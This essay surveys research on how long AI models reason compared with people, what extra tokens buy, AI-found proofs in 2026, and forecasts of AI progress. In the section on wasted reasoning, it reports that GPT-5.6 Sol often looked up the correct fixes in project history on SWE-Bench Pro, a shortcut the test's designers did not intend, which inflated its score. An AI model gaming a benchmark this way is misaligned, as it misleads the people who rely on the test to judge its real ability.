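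Hu objected that a model's chain of thought may not describe the computation that produces its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports evidence for this. Researchers at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' chains had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. De Varda and colleagues accept that a chain need not describe the computation accurately. They argue that its length can still measure effort, just as people's response times are informative even when their accounts of their own thinking are inaccurate.

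That reply is partly convincing, because an unfaithful chain still adds forward passes and the study counted tokens without relying on their content. But if up to 60% of the steps make little difference, the token count is only a rough measure of N.

Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, pointing out that a bird and a car both take longer to travel further, but only the car has an engine. De Varda and colleagues agree that they haven't shown a shared mechanism and say the match still needs explaining. Part of the explanation may lie in the problems themselves, since any solver without a shortcut will spend longer on a sum that takes more dependent steps.

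The problems themselves can't fully explain the correlation between models' token counts and people's times. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned by imitating the written chains of larger reasoning models. On the same problems, the larger models' token counts had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's times, compared with 0.34 for the smaller models. The smaller models had learned to write long chains without learning which problems needed them.

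### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people's times depends on how much a model reasons. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types of problem, leaving out ARC because it may depend more on visual than on verbal reasoning. The match was almost the same at all three settings.

The setting barely changed the number of tokens, however, and had no real effect on arithmetic. Hu and Wang acknowledge that we can learn little from an unchanged match if the chains don't get longer. They conclude that the setting caps the length of the chains, while training determines how much of that allowance the model uses on each problem. This is plausible for easy problems, which the models finish well below the cap. It doesn't hold for every model and prompt, since GPT-6 Astra's delays before answering imply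 about 60 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest.

The arithmetic results are more informative. Harder sums, such as those with carrying or with three numbers instead of two, took more tokens than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower on sums with carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference. We would have no reason to expect such a detailed match if the reasoning chains were mostly padding.

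Reading time can make the match look better than it is, because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may also lead the model to write more. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of length. He gave 120 people the beginning and end of 160 very short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the wrong one is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

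For seven reasoning models, the correlation between token counts and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The best model's token counts accounted for about 35% of the variation that any predictor could explain, given the noise in the response times. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

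People and models also tended to get the same stories wrong. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models reason about the stories instead of remembering the answers. The overlap could also mean that some stories have two defensible explanations, in which case neither the people nor the model made much of a mistake.

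### Several problems in one prompt

Models generally use more tokens on harder questions, but they don't adjust their token use correctly when questions are combined. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. They joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects and tested ten models. The token counts for the pairs differed from the expected totals by 32% to 53%, depending on the model. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring problem than on a longer problem that combined the same squaring with a sum.

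Better judgement of effort seems to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained four small models on correct solutions to single and combined questions. They chose solutions so that the length for each combined question was as close as possible to the total length for its single questions. Across six tests, these models scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher on average than copies trained on randomly chosen correct solutions.

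Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found that models usually spend too little effort on combined tasks. They put up to 20 unrelated questions in one prompt and counted the tokens spent on each. If a prompt contains k questions, the share of its usual tokens that each question gets is roughly

k^m

The typical value of m was −0.54, which means that when ten questions are asked together, each gets about 29% of the tokens it would get alone. This happened even though nearly all the answers stayed well within the models' length limits.

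The models shorten their reasoning by about the same proportion on hard and easy questions. They can cut most of the tokens on an easy question without losing accuracy, but they often fail when they shorten their reasoning on a question that needs a long chain. Claude Opus 5 answered a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in three out of three separate attempts at each, but its accuracy fell by about seven points when it had to answer ten of them together.

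Models can also divide their effort poorly when given a stated limit. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each worth a stated number of points, with one token limit for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used the most tokens on the early ones and almost ignored the point values. DeepSeek-V4 Flash seriously attempted an average of 4.5 questions in the 10-question exam and 4.7 in the 20-question exam. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but still didn't favour those worth more points.

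None of these three studies tested people on the same combinations, so they don't show that people would do better. The players in Russek and colleagues' chess data also adjusted less than they should have as their clocks ran down.

### How people hurry

Changing a language model's effort setting changes N but hardly affects t. People may be able to change t as well. Prystawski and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, using five coloured lights connected in a chain. Each light was either always in the same state as its neighbour or always in the opposite state.

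The 162 participants first learned how neighbouring lights were related. Then they saw the state of one light and had to predict the state of another, up to four places away. Half had no time limit and half had five seconds to answer. The median response time was 3.5 seconds without the limit and 2.5 seconds with it.

Prystawski and Goodman expected hurried people to do well on neighbouring lights, whose relationships they had learned, and to guess on the others. Instead, accuracy fell substantially even for neighbouring lights, and hurried people did not lose noticeably more on distant pairs. They seem to have gone through the same steps with more errors in each. Two errors cancel out, because each light has only two states, so if every step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of a right answer after n steps is

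(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

| Error rate per step | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 61% | 56% |

To imitate hurrying in a language model, researchers trained small eight-layer transformers on the same task and took predictions from layers before the last. The models still went through every light in the chain, but with less computation per light. Predictions from the fourth layer resembled those of hurried people, and predictions from the sixth resembled those of people without a time limit.

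The experiment doesn't settle how people respond to time pressure. Prystawski and Goodman point out that people might reason carefully until time runs out and then guess. The task also had no easy heuristic, so the experiment couldn't show whether people switch to one when rushed.

### From intuitive errors to stricter rules

Earlier comparisons of people and models concentrated on such heuristics. One is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People often accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because they believe its conclusion. Prystawski and Goodman cite experiments in which a time limit made this error more common, and a 2024 study that found the same bias in language models. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject of an argument affects judgements that should depend only on its form.

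Cognitive reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 study, found that errors like this appeared in OpenAI's earlier models as they grew larger and then disappeared in ChatGPT. The questions are so widely published that a model may have memorized the answers.

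In 2024, Aoki and colleagues studied longer deductions in *First Heuristic Then Rational*. They found that models relied less on superficial cues, such as words shared with the question, as they came closer to the answer.

Models have changed since these studies and no longer share some typical human biases. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared people and models on questions about cause and effect. Suppose a burglar or an earthquake could have set off an alarm. Learning that there was an earthquake should make a burglar less likely, but people tend not to lower their estimate enough. Most of the models did not share this bias and followed the stated rules more strictly than people. People seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned, which can be sensible in real life.

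Newer models can still take shortcuts when they reason briefly. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* studied how the way options are presented, such as having one selected by default, influences which one a model picks. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to presentation, but in the default-option test, running GPT-5 at even low effort cost almost 30 times as much as at minimal effort.

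### Wrong answers rebuilt as programs

An accuracy score doesn't show what rule a solver followed to reach a wrong answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such rules from wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They used 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

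For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that carries out the correct rule. A language model then changed a few of the program's lines to try to produce a particular wrong answer that a person or model had given. The researchers ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing for a couple of misplaced cells in larger grids. They found a matching program for about half of people's wrong attempts and 51% to 63% of the models'.

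In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. This heuristic avoids comparing the shapes.

The programs behind wrong answers were shorter than the correct ones. The editing procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with hand-written correct programs, the programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals, while the control programs were only 5.2% shorter. The models' errors showed the same tendency, and it became stronger as accuracy fell:

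| Model and effort | Accuracy | How much shorter its error programs were than control programs | Errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 29% | 43% |

People scored about 60% on a single attempt. Their most common error, at 45%, was also to use the wrong feature, such as choosing the shape by its position. With more effort, GPT-OSS-120B made fewer errors, and more of the remaining ones were of this kind, which kept much of the correct rule.

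About a fifth of people's reconstructed rules fitted some examples but not all. These partial rules fitted the first examples on the screen more often than the last. People may therefore check the examples in order and stop once a rule looks good enough, as Simon's house seller stops at an acceptable offer. But the puzzles' designers may have put the simplest examples first, which would produce the same pattern.

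Because the method can't lengthen a program, it will miss many errors in which someone invented a rule more complicated than the right one. Half of people's wrong attempts remain unexplained, so the results show that many errors are simplifications, but not that most are.

### Where people and models differ

People and models often fail on different puzzles, even though their errors look alike. On a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty, the match between people and each model setting was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between model settings, it was 0.49 to 0.82. De Varda and colleagues found a close match in effort, but problems that take people and models similar amounts of work can still give them different chances of success.

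The errors also differ in their details. The programs for the models' errors contained an extra arithmetic operation, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step (about 12%, compared with 2% to 9% for models).

LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to use these differences to tell human errors from machine errors. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified the human one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. They did little better than guessing for Qwen3.5-27B and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, the two settings that were more accurate than people. More reasoning seems to make a model's remaining mistakes harder to distinguish from a person's.

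### Why effort matters on some problems

Lowering the effort setting reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on ARC by 47 points, but Vankov and colleagues found almost no effect in five of six other tasks. Hu and Wang likewise report that accuracy hardly changed. The obvious explanation is that ARC is harder. The model can finish an easy sum at any setting, but on an ARC puzzle it may have to try several rules and check each against all the examples, and a low setting may stop it too soon.

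These studies also used different kinds of problems. ARC requires a solver to find a rule in coloured shapes and then produce a whole grid, which may take extra effort whether or not the puzzle is hard. A better test compares easy and hard problems of the same kind.

Arthur tested GPT-OSS-20B on the short stories at low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort raised overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%, or six more correct answers out of 160. On the 52 stories that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, or eight more correct answers. On the other 108, the model got two fewer right. A gain of eight stories with one small model is modest evidence, but it supports the idea that extra effort helps more on harder problems, because the type of problem stayed the same.

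Longer reasoning does not help with every hard problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on two simpler tests, and the paper concludes that long reasoning does harm when the tasks become very complex. The obscure factual questions in Zhao, Hooi and Ng's study were also hard, but longer reasoning couldn't supply facts the models lacked.

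More reasoning effort should help when a low setting cuts off useful work and the model can recognise a better answer. ARC puzzles meet the second condition unusually well, because a solver can test every rule against the examples. At low effort, 20% of the rules recovered from GPT-OSS-120B's errors fitted some but not all of the examples, compared with 40% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model. This difference would be expected if GPT-OSS-120B stopped searching earlier at low effort, though the two models also differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to sort the ARC puzzles by difficulty and count GPT-OSS-120B's tokens at each setting.

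## What more thinking time adds to AI performance

A chip that generates tokens ten times as fast can produce the same answer in a tenth of the time, or ten times as much reasoning in the same time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that their chip would cut an average reasoning turn by a small AI agent from 2.46 seconds to 57 milliseconds, without changing what the agent does.

The value of the second gain depends on how much the extra tokens improve the model's answers. Researchers usually measure this by running one model at several effort settings, which changes the number of tokens, N, but not the model's weights. If accuracy keeps rising as the model writes more, a faster chip can make it more capable under a deadline, but if accuracy levels off, something other than speed is the bottleneck.

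### What 2.5 times the tokens bought

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published such a curve in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model it released in September. Users choose an effort level, b, from 1 to 100. During training, DeepSeek rewarded right answers and subtracted a penalty for every reasoning token:

penalty per token = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty at the lowest effort level used in training, b_min, and τ controls how quickly the penalty falls. Each time b rises by τ, the penalty per token drops to 37% of its previous value. At high effort, the model therefore learns to keep reasoning for gains that wouldn't justify the extra tokens at low effort. This resembles Lieder and Griffiths's formula for how long a person should think, except that DeepSeek sets the penalty for thinking.

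Raising the effort from 25 to 100 gave these results, for roughly 2.5 times as many tokens:

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs done by typing commands) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

On the reasoning tests the model gained 9.2 points. If accuracy rises by the same amount whenever the number of tokens grows by the same factor, that is

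9.2 / log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 23 points for every tenfold increase in tokens

By this rule, ten times the tokens would raise the model's score from 76.3% to 99%, and a hundred times would raise it to 122%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten before the tokens increase a hundredfold.

DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the gains have already started to level off. Effort levels of 60 to 80 achieve most of the maximum's accuracy with less than half its tokens. Since effort 25 uses about 40% of the maximum's tokens, most of the gain must come from a fairly small increase in tokens. If seven of the 9.2 points come within the first half of the maximum's tokens, the last doubling adds only 2.2 points, or about 7 points per tenfold increase. The figure of 23 points per tenfold increase averages a steep stretch and a nearly flat one, and any extra tokens from a faster chip would fall on the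 flat one.

The eight tests in the average also differ in how much more thinking time can improve scores. SimpleQA-Verified measures factual recall, and longer reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned. On GPQA Diamond, the model already scores 90.9% at full effort, so it has little room to improve.

### Where the extra tokens help

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, compared 151 runs of AI models on seven tests. They score each step up in effort by dividing the points gained by the factor by which the tokens grew. The factors in this table follow from their scores:

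| Model and change in effort | Test | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | GPQA Diamond | 1.7 | +0.3 points |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.3 | −0.5 |
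| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 | +2.4 |

The last of these steps was the best, at about 12 points per tenfold increase. Wani and colleagues think the two declines may come from overthinking, in which a model reaches a good answer but abandons it as it keeps reasoning. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of 1.7 points is about three questions and could be due to chance.

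They also argue that the type of task matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning helps most when each step builds on the last, as in competition mathematics, and least when the model mainly has to recall something. On AIME, GPT-5.2's medium setting gained about eight points over a version without reasoning for each multiple of the tokens that version used. On MMLU-Pro, it gained 1.3 points. This fits the theory about problems that need serial steps, though the tests also differ in how much room the models had to improve.

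Gains are much larger when a low effort setting or a token limit was cutting useful work short, as apparently happened with GPT-OSS-120B on the ARC puzzles. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated scientific research. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 32 of the 84 harder cases at its default effort with a limit of 16,384 tokens per call, and 57 at maximum effort with a limit of 393,216. Its gap to a stronger model shrank from 46 points to 17, so nearly two-thirds of the original gap was due to the lower effort setting and token limit. The comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

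Even then, the gains can stop quickly. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), an older DeepSeek model tried to build 47 small video games. It succeeded on 7 at low effort and 19 at high effort, which used 3.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Maximum effort used 37% more tokens than high effort and produced 18 successes.

### One long chain or many attempts

A developer can also spend extra tokens on several separate attempts at the same problem. These can run in parallel, so they need more chips but not faster ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a reliable check can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

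1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 10% of the time would then solve the problem 65% of the time with ten attempts.

Without a way to check its answers, the model has to choose among them by some other method, such as a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes 11 attempts. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the attempts come from the same weights and tend to share the same mistakes.

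Parallel attempts can't replace a long chain of reasoning when the steps depend on one another. If a solution takes 8,000 tokens in sequence, ten attempts of 1,000 tokens each will all stop too soon, while one attempt of 10,000 tokens has room to finish. In the time a slow chip takes to write 1,000 tokens, a chip ten times as fast can make either the long attempt or all ten short ones, while ten slow chips can make only the short ones.

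DeepSeek compared single agents with teams under the same deadlines. In a team, a lead agent assigns parts of a job to other agents, and they all edit the same files and message each other. DeepSeek trained the teams to avoid long chains of dependent work by penalizing the time the longest chain took.

| Test of long software projects | Deadline | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
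| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

Teams did better than single agents at every deadline, but a single agent with a long deadline did much better than a team with an hour. On ProgramBench, teammates also helped more when the deadline was longer, adding less than one point in an hour and almost ten in eight hours. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best team setup it had found with the best single-agent setup, and it did not hold total computation equal.

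The deadlines give a rough idea of how much a faster chip would help an agent. A single agent gains about 8 points on ProgramBench and 14 on FrontierSWE for each tenfold increase in time. A chip ten times as fast would add less than that, because it wouldn't shorten the time agents spend waiting for tests.

### How much reasoning is wasted

If much of a long reasoning chain adds nothing, a model could answer faster without new hardware. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* by cutting chains short. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the chains of a larger one, on the MATH-500 problems. After the cut, they inserted a sentence telling the model that it had enough information and should answer.

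| Share of the chain kept | Share of originally correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | over 90% |
| 50% | about three-quarters |
| 25% | nearly half |

Han and colleagues conclude that the later steps contribute little. That overstates the result, because halving the chain lost a quarter of the right answers. A cut at a fixed point also falls too early on some problems and too late on others. Their next experiment gives better evidence of wasted steps. They trained an even smaller model to stop by itself by rewarding short correct answers, and on a set of olympiad problems its answers became 46% shorter while its accuracy rose by 4.6%.

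Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B much less likely to write "wait", "hmm", "however" and similar words, which often introduce rechecks of points already settled. On MATH-500, this saved about 1,000 tokens per answer with little loss of accuracy. They also found that inserting "wait" into answers that had none raised the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 positions a hundredfold.

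Wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as right ones. This doesn't prove that the words cause errors, since a model may use more of them on problems it can't solve.

Both studies used small models from early 2025 that had learned by imitation. Hu and Wang's comparison suggests that such models are poor judges of when a long chain is needed, so they may waste more thinking than most. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2026 at every available effort setting. On the tasks a model solved at every setting, extra effort could not improve the result, yet the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

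The cost came partly from longer chains of reasoning and partly from extra rounds of work. SWE-Bench Pro tests software repairs. On the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Models at high effort also checked their work more often, including on tasks they still failed.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up answers rather than reasoning. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, models could find the correct repair in the project's history, which the test's designers didn't intend. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

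Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save steps either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, could solve at every setting, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Without reasoning, it wrote less before each action but needed far more actions, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Sun and colleagues also tried starting every task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if the first attempt failed a check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. Some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt, and the method needs an accurate check of the first, which real tasks often don't provide. When the models chose their own effort from the task description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

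Wasted tokens matter less on a faster chip. Sun and colleagues priced a user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that waiting made up over 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. At the same price per token, a chip ten times as fast would cut that total by more than 70%, even if the model wrote just as many unnecessary tokens.

### The mathematics of 2026

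Famous open problems are a harder test of extra thinking because nobody knows how to solve them. In summer 2026, OpenAI gave an internal version of its Astra model ten problems in mathematics and computer science, with no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. The model solved all ten. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. He contrasts this with the $100,000 in tokens that Anthropic spent using Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

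If a million tokens cost $20, then $2,000 would pay for 100 million. Generating them in a single chain would take 23 days at 50 tokens a second, or 37 hours at 750. Splitting them equally among a hundred parallel chains, each running at 50 tokens a second, would take under six hours. OpenAI's cost figure fits all of these cases, so we can infer little from it about how much serial depth the proofs needed.

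The figure also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company tried other major problems without success. If the model solved one problem in ten and each attempt cost $2,000, each solution would cost $20,000.

Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well because software can check a proof. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out an argument in full, and the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass the check are kept.

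Checking parts of a proof separately helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 parts and the model gets each right in one attempt out of ten. It would need about 10^100 attempts if it could check only the complete proof, but if it could check each part, it would need about ten attempts per part, or 1,000 in all. More computation can then finish the proof, provided someone or something has already found the right 100 parts. Choosing those parts is closer to what a chess master does when picking the few moves worth calculating.

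Several of the year's results seem to have involved new ideas as well as search. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the counterexample as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. One of the ten summer results extended work that the computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes an object the model constructed for another of the ten as "simple, easy-to-describe".

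In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Proofs found with AI vary greatly in length. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a Navier–Stokes result that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times, their 79-page paper proves that under these equations a calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force.

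The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is far longer. According to Understanding AI, it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released it on the same day as the Navier–Stokes paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

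None of the accounts says how much computation was used, but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. If a line averages ten tokens, one copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second would need 39 days just to write the final code once, leaving almost no time to find the proof. Unless ordinary programs generated much of the code, Claude must have run faster than that or in many copies at once.

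In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He chose the approach of combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. The argument is based on an earlier proof of a related result, but that proof relies on a property that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of transformations, of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. For numbers up to a million, the chain would have a length of 1,000. Alpöge says this was one of tens of contributions that astonished him.

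Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole proof yet. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof's length doesn't mean it lacks ideas, since Lean requires every small step to be written out. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, perhaps very soon. According to Understanding AI, the proof is still too long and rough to show whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

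The mathematician Daniel Litt finds some AI results impressive, including the one on Erdős's conjecture, according to the summary of *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a podcast published in September. He thinks models are good at long calculations, combining known methods and searching through huge numbers of possibilities, but weaker at intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

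More computation should most directly improve the strengths on Litt's list. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof partly fits the list, since he chose the approach. Claude's proposal for the chain fits less easily, because it supplied a missing idea and not just more calculation.

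## What the two views imply for forecasts of AI progress

If time per step is the bottleneck, a model should become more capable whenever its chip gets faster or its user pays for more computation per answer, and forecasters can rely mostly on hardware trends. If missing shortcuts are the bottleneck, capability should depend on training, data and whether the model can learn from its own work. Progress could then stall while chips keep improving, or jump without new hardware because a better training method can run on existing chips.

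| Change | If speed is the bottleneck | If missing shortcuts are the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on a chip ten times as fast | solves more problems under a deadline | gives the same wrong answers sooner |
| A better-trained model on the same chips | small gain | large gain, possibly a sudden one |
| A model that keeps what it learns while working | small gain | keeps improving, as a person does |

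Total spending on chips can't show which view is right, because learning shortcuts also takes computation. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to acquire its judgement. A useful test has to distinguish computation used for training from computation used for producing answers, or the effects of better hardware from those of better methods.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his 2014 book on superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, four years of work would take about three and a half hours. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. To illustrate this kind, he compares people with animals such as chimpanzees,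 whose disadvantage is not mainly a lack of time.

Bostrom also argued that either kind could eventually create the other, because a fast enough mind could do the research needed to build a better one. Speed therefore matters more than it first appears, but only if research is mostly thinking. In cell biology, for example, even a very fast thinker has to wait for the cells to grow.

### Forecasts based on the brain's computation

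Moravec's comparison of computers with brains has modern successors. In 2020, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computation. He judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it, though anything from 10^13 to 10^17 was plausible. In the same year, Ajeya Cotra used such figures to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI model capable of transforming the economy. One of her estimates assumes that training takes as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up:

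10^15 operations/s × 10^9 s (about 32 years) = 10^24 operations

Another estimate, which counts the computation of every nervous system in the history of evolution, is about 10^41 operations. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^17, mainly because of how they treat inherited shortcuts. A baby is born with a brain that evolution has already prepared for learning. The lower estimate leaves out the computation behind this preparation, while the higher one includes all of it, even the failed attempts.

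Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain uses is little guide to how much a machine with a different design would need. Such forecasts count steps but ignore shortcuts that reduce the number of steps needed. In chess, for example, Deep Blue examined 23 billion positions for a move, while the searchless network needs about 30. GPT-4 is another reason not to rely on operation counts. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the lower figure, yet it fell far short of an educated adult at most long tasks.

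Carlsmith had already cautioned that having enough hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Cotra's forecast makes some allowance for shortcuts because it estimates the computation needed for training, when a model learns them. It also assumes that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. This answers part of the objection but makes the forecast depend heavily on guesses about algorithms. Cotra's median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040 within two years, though no discovery about the brain prompted the change.

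### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This measures progress without an estimate of the brain's computation. Understanding AI gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and three hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with METR's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold.

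The measure is based on the assumption that a task is harder if it takes an expert longer, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. But the time an expert needs depends partly on human shortcuts. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person minutes and a processor almost no time. A person can also sometimes see in a second what is wrong with a picture when a model cannot. The time a task takes a person is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it is for a model only if the two have similar shortcuts for that task.

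METR's horizons also depend on whose time it uses. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that people who know a project well may be more than twice as fast as those who are new to it. Halving all the human times would halve every horizon, but with tenfold growth a year, models would make up the difference in less than four months. The bigger problem is that the gap may widen on longer tasks, because people learn about a project as they work on it, and a ten-minute task gives them little chance to do so.

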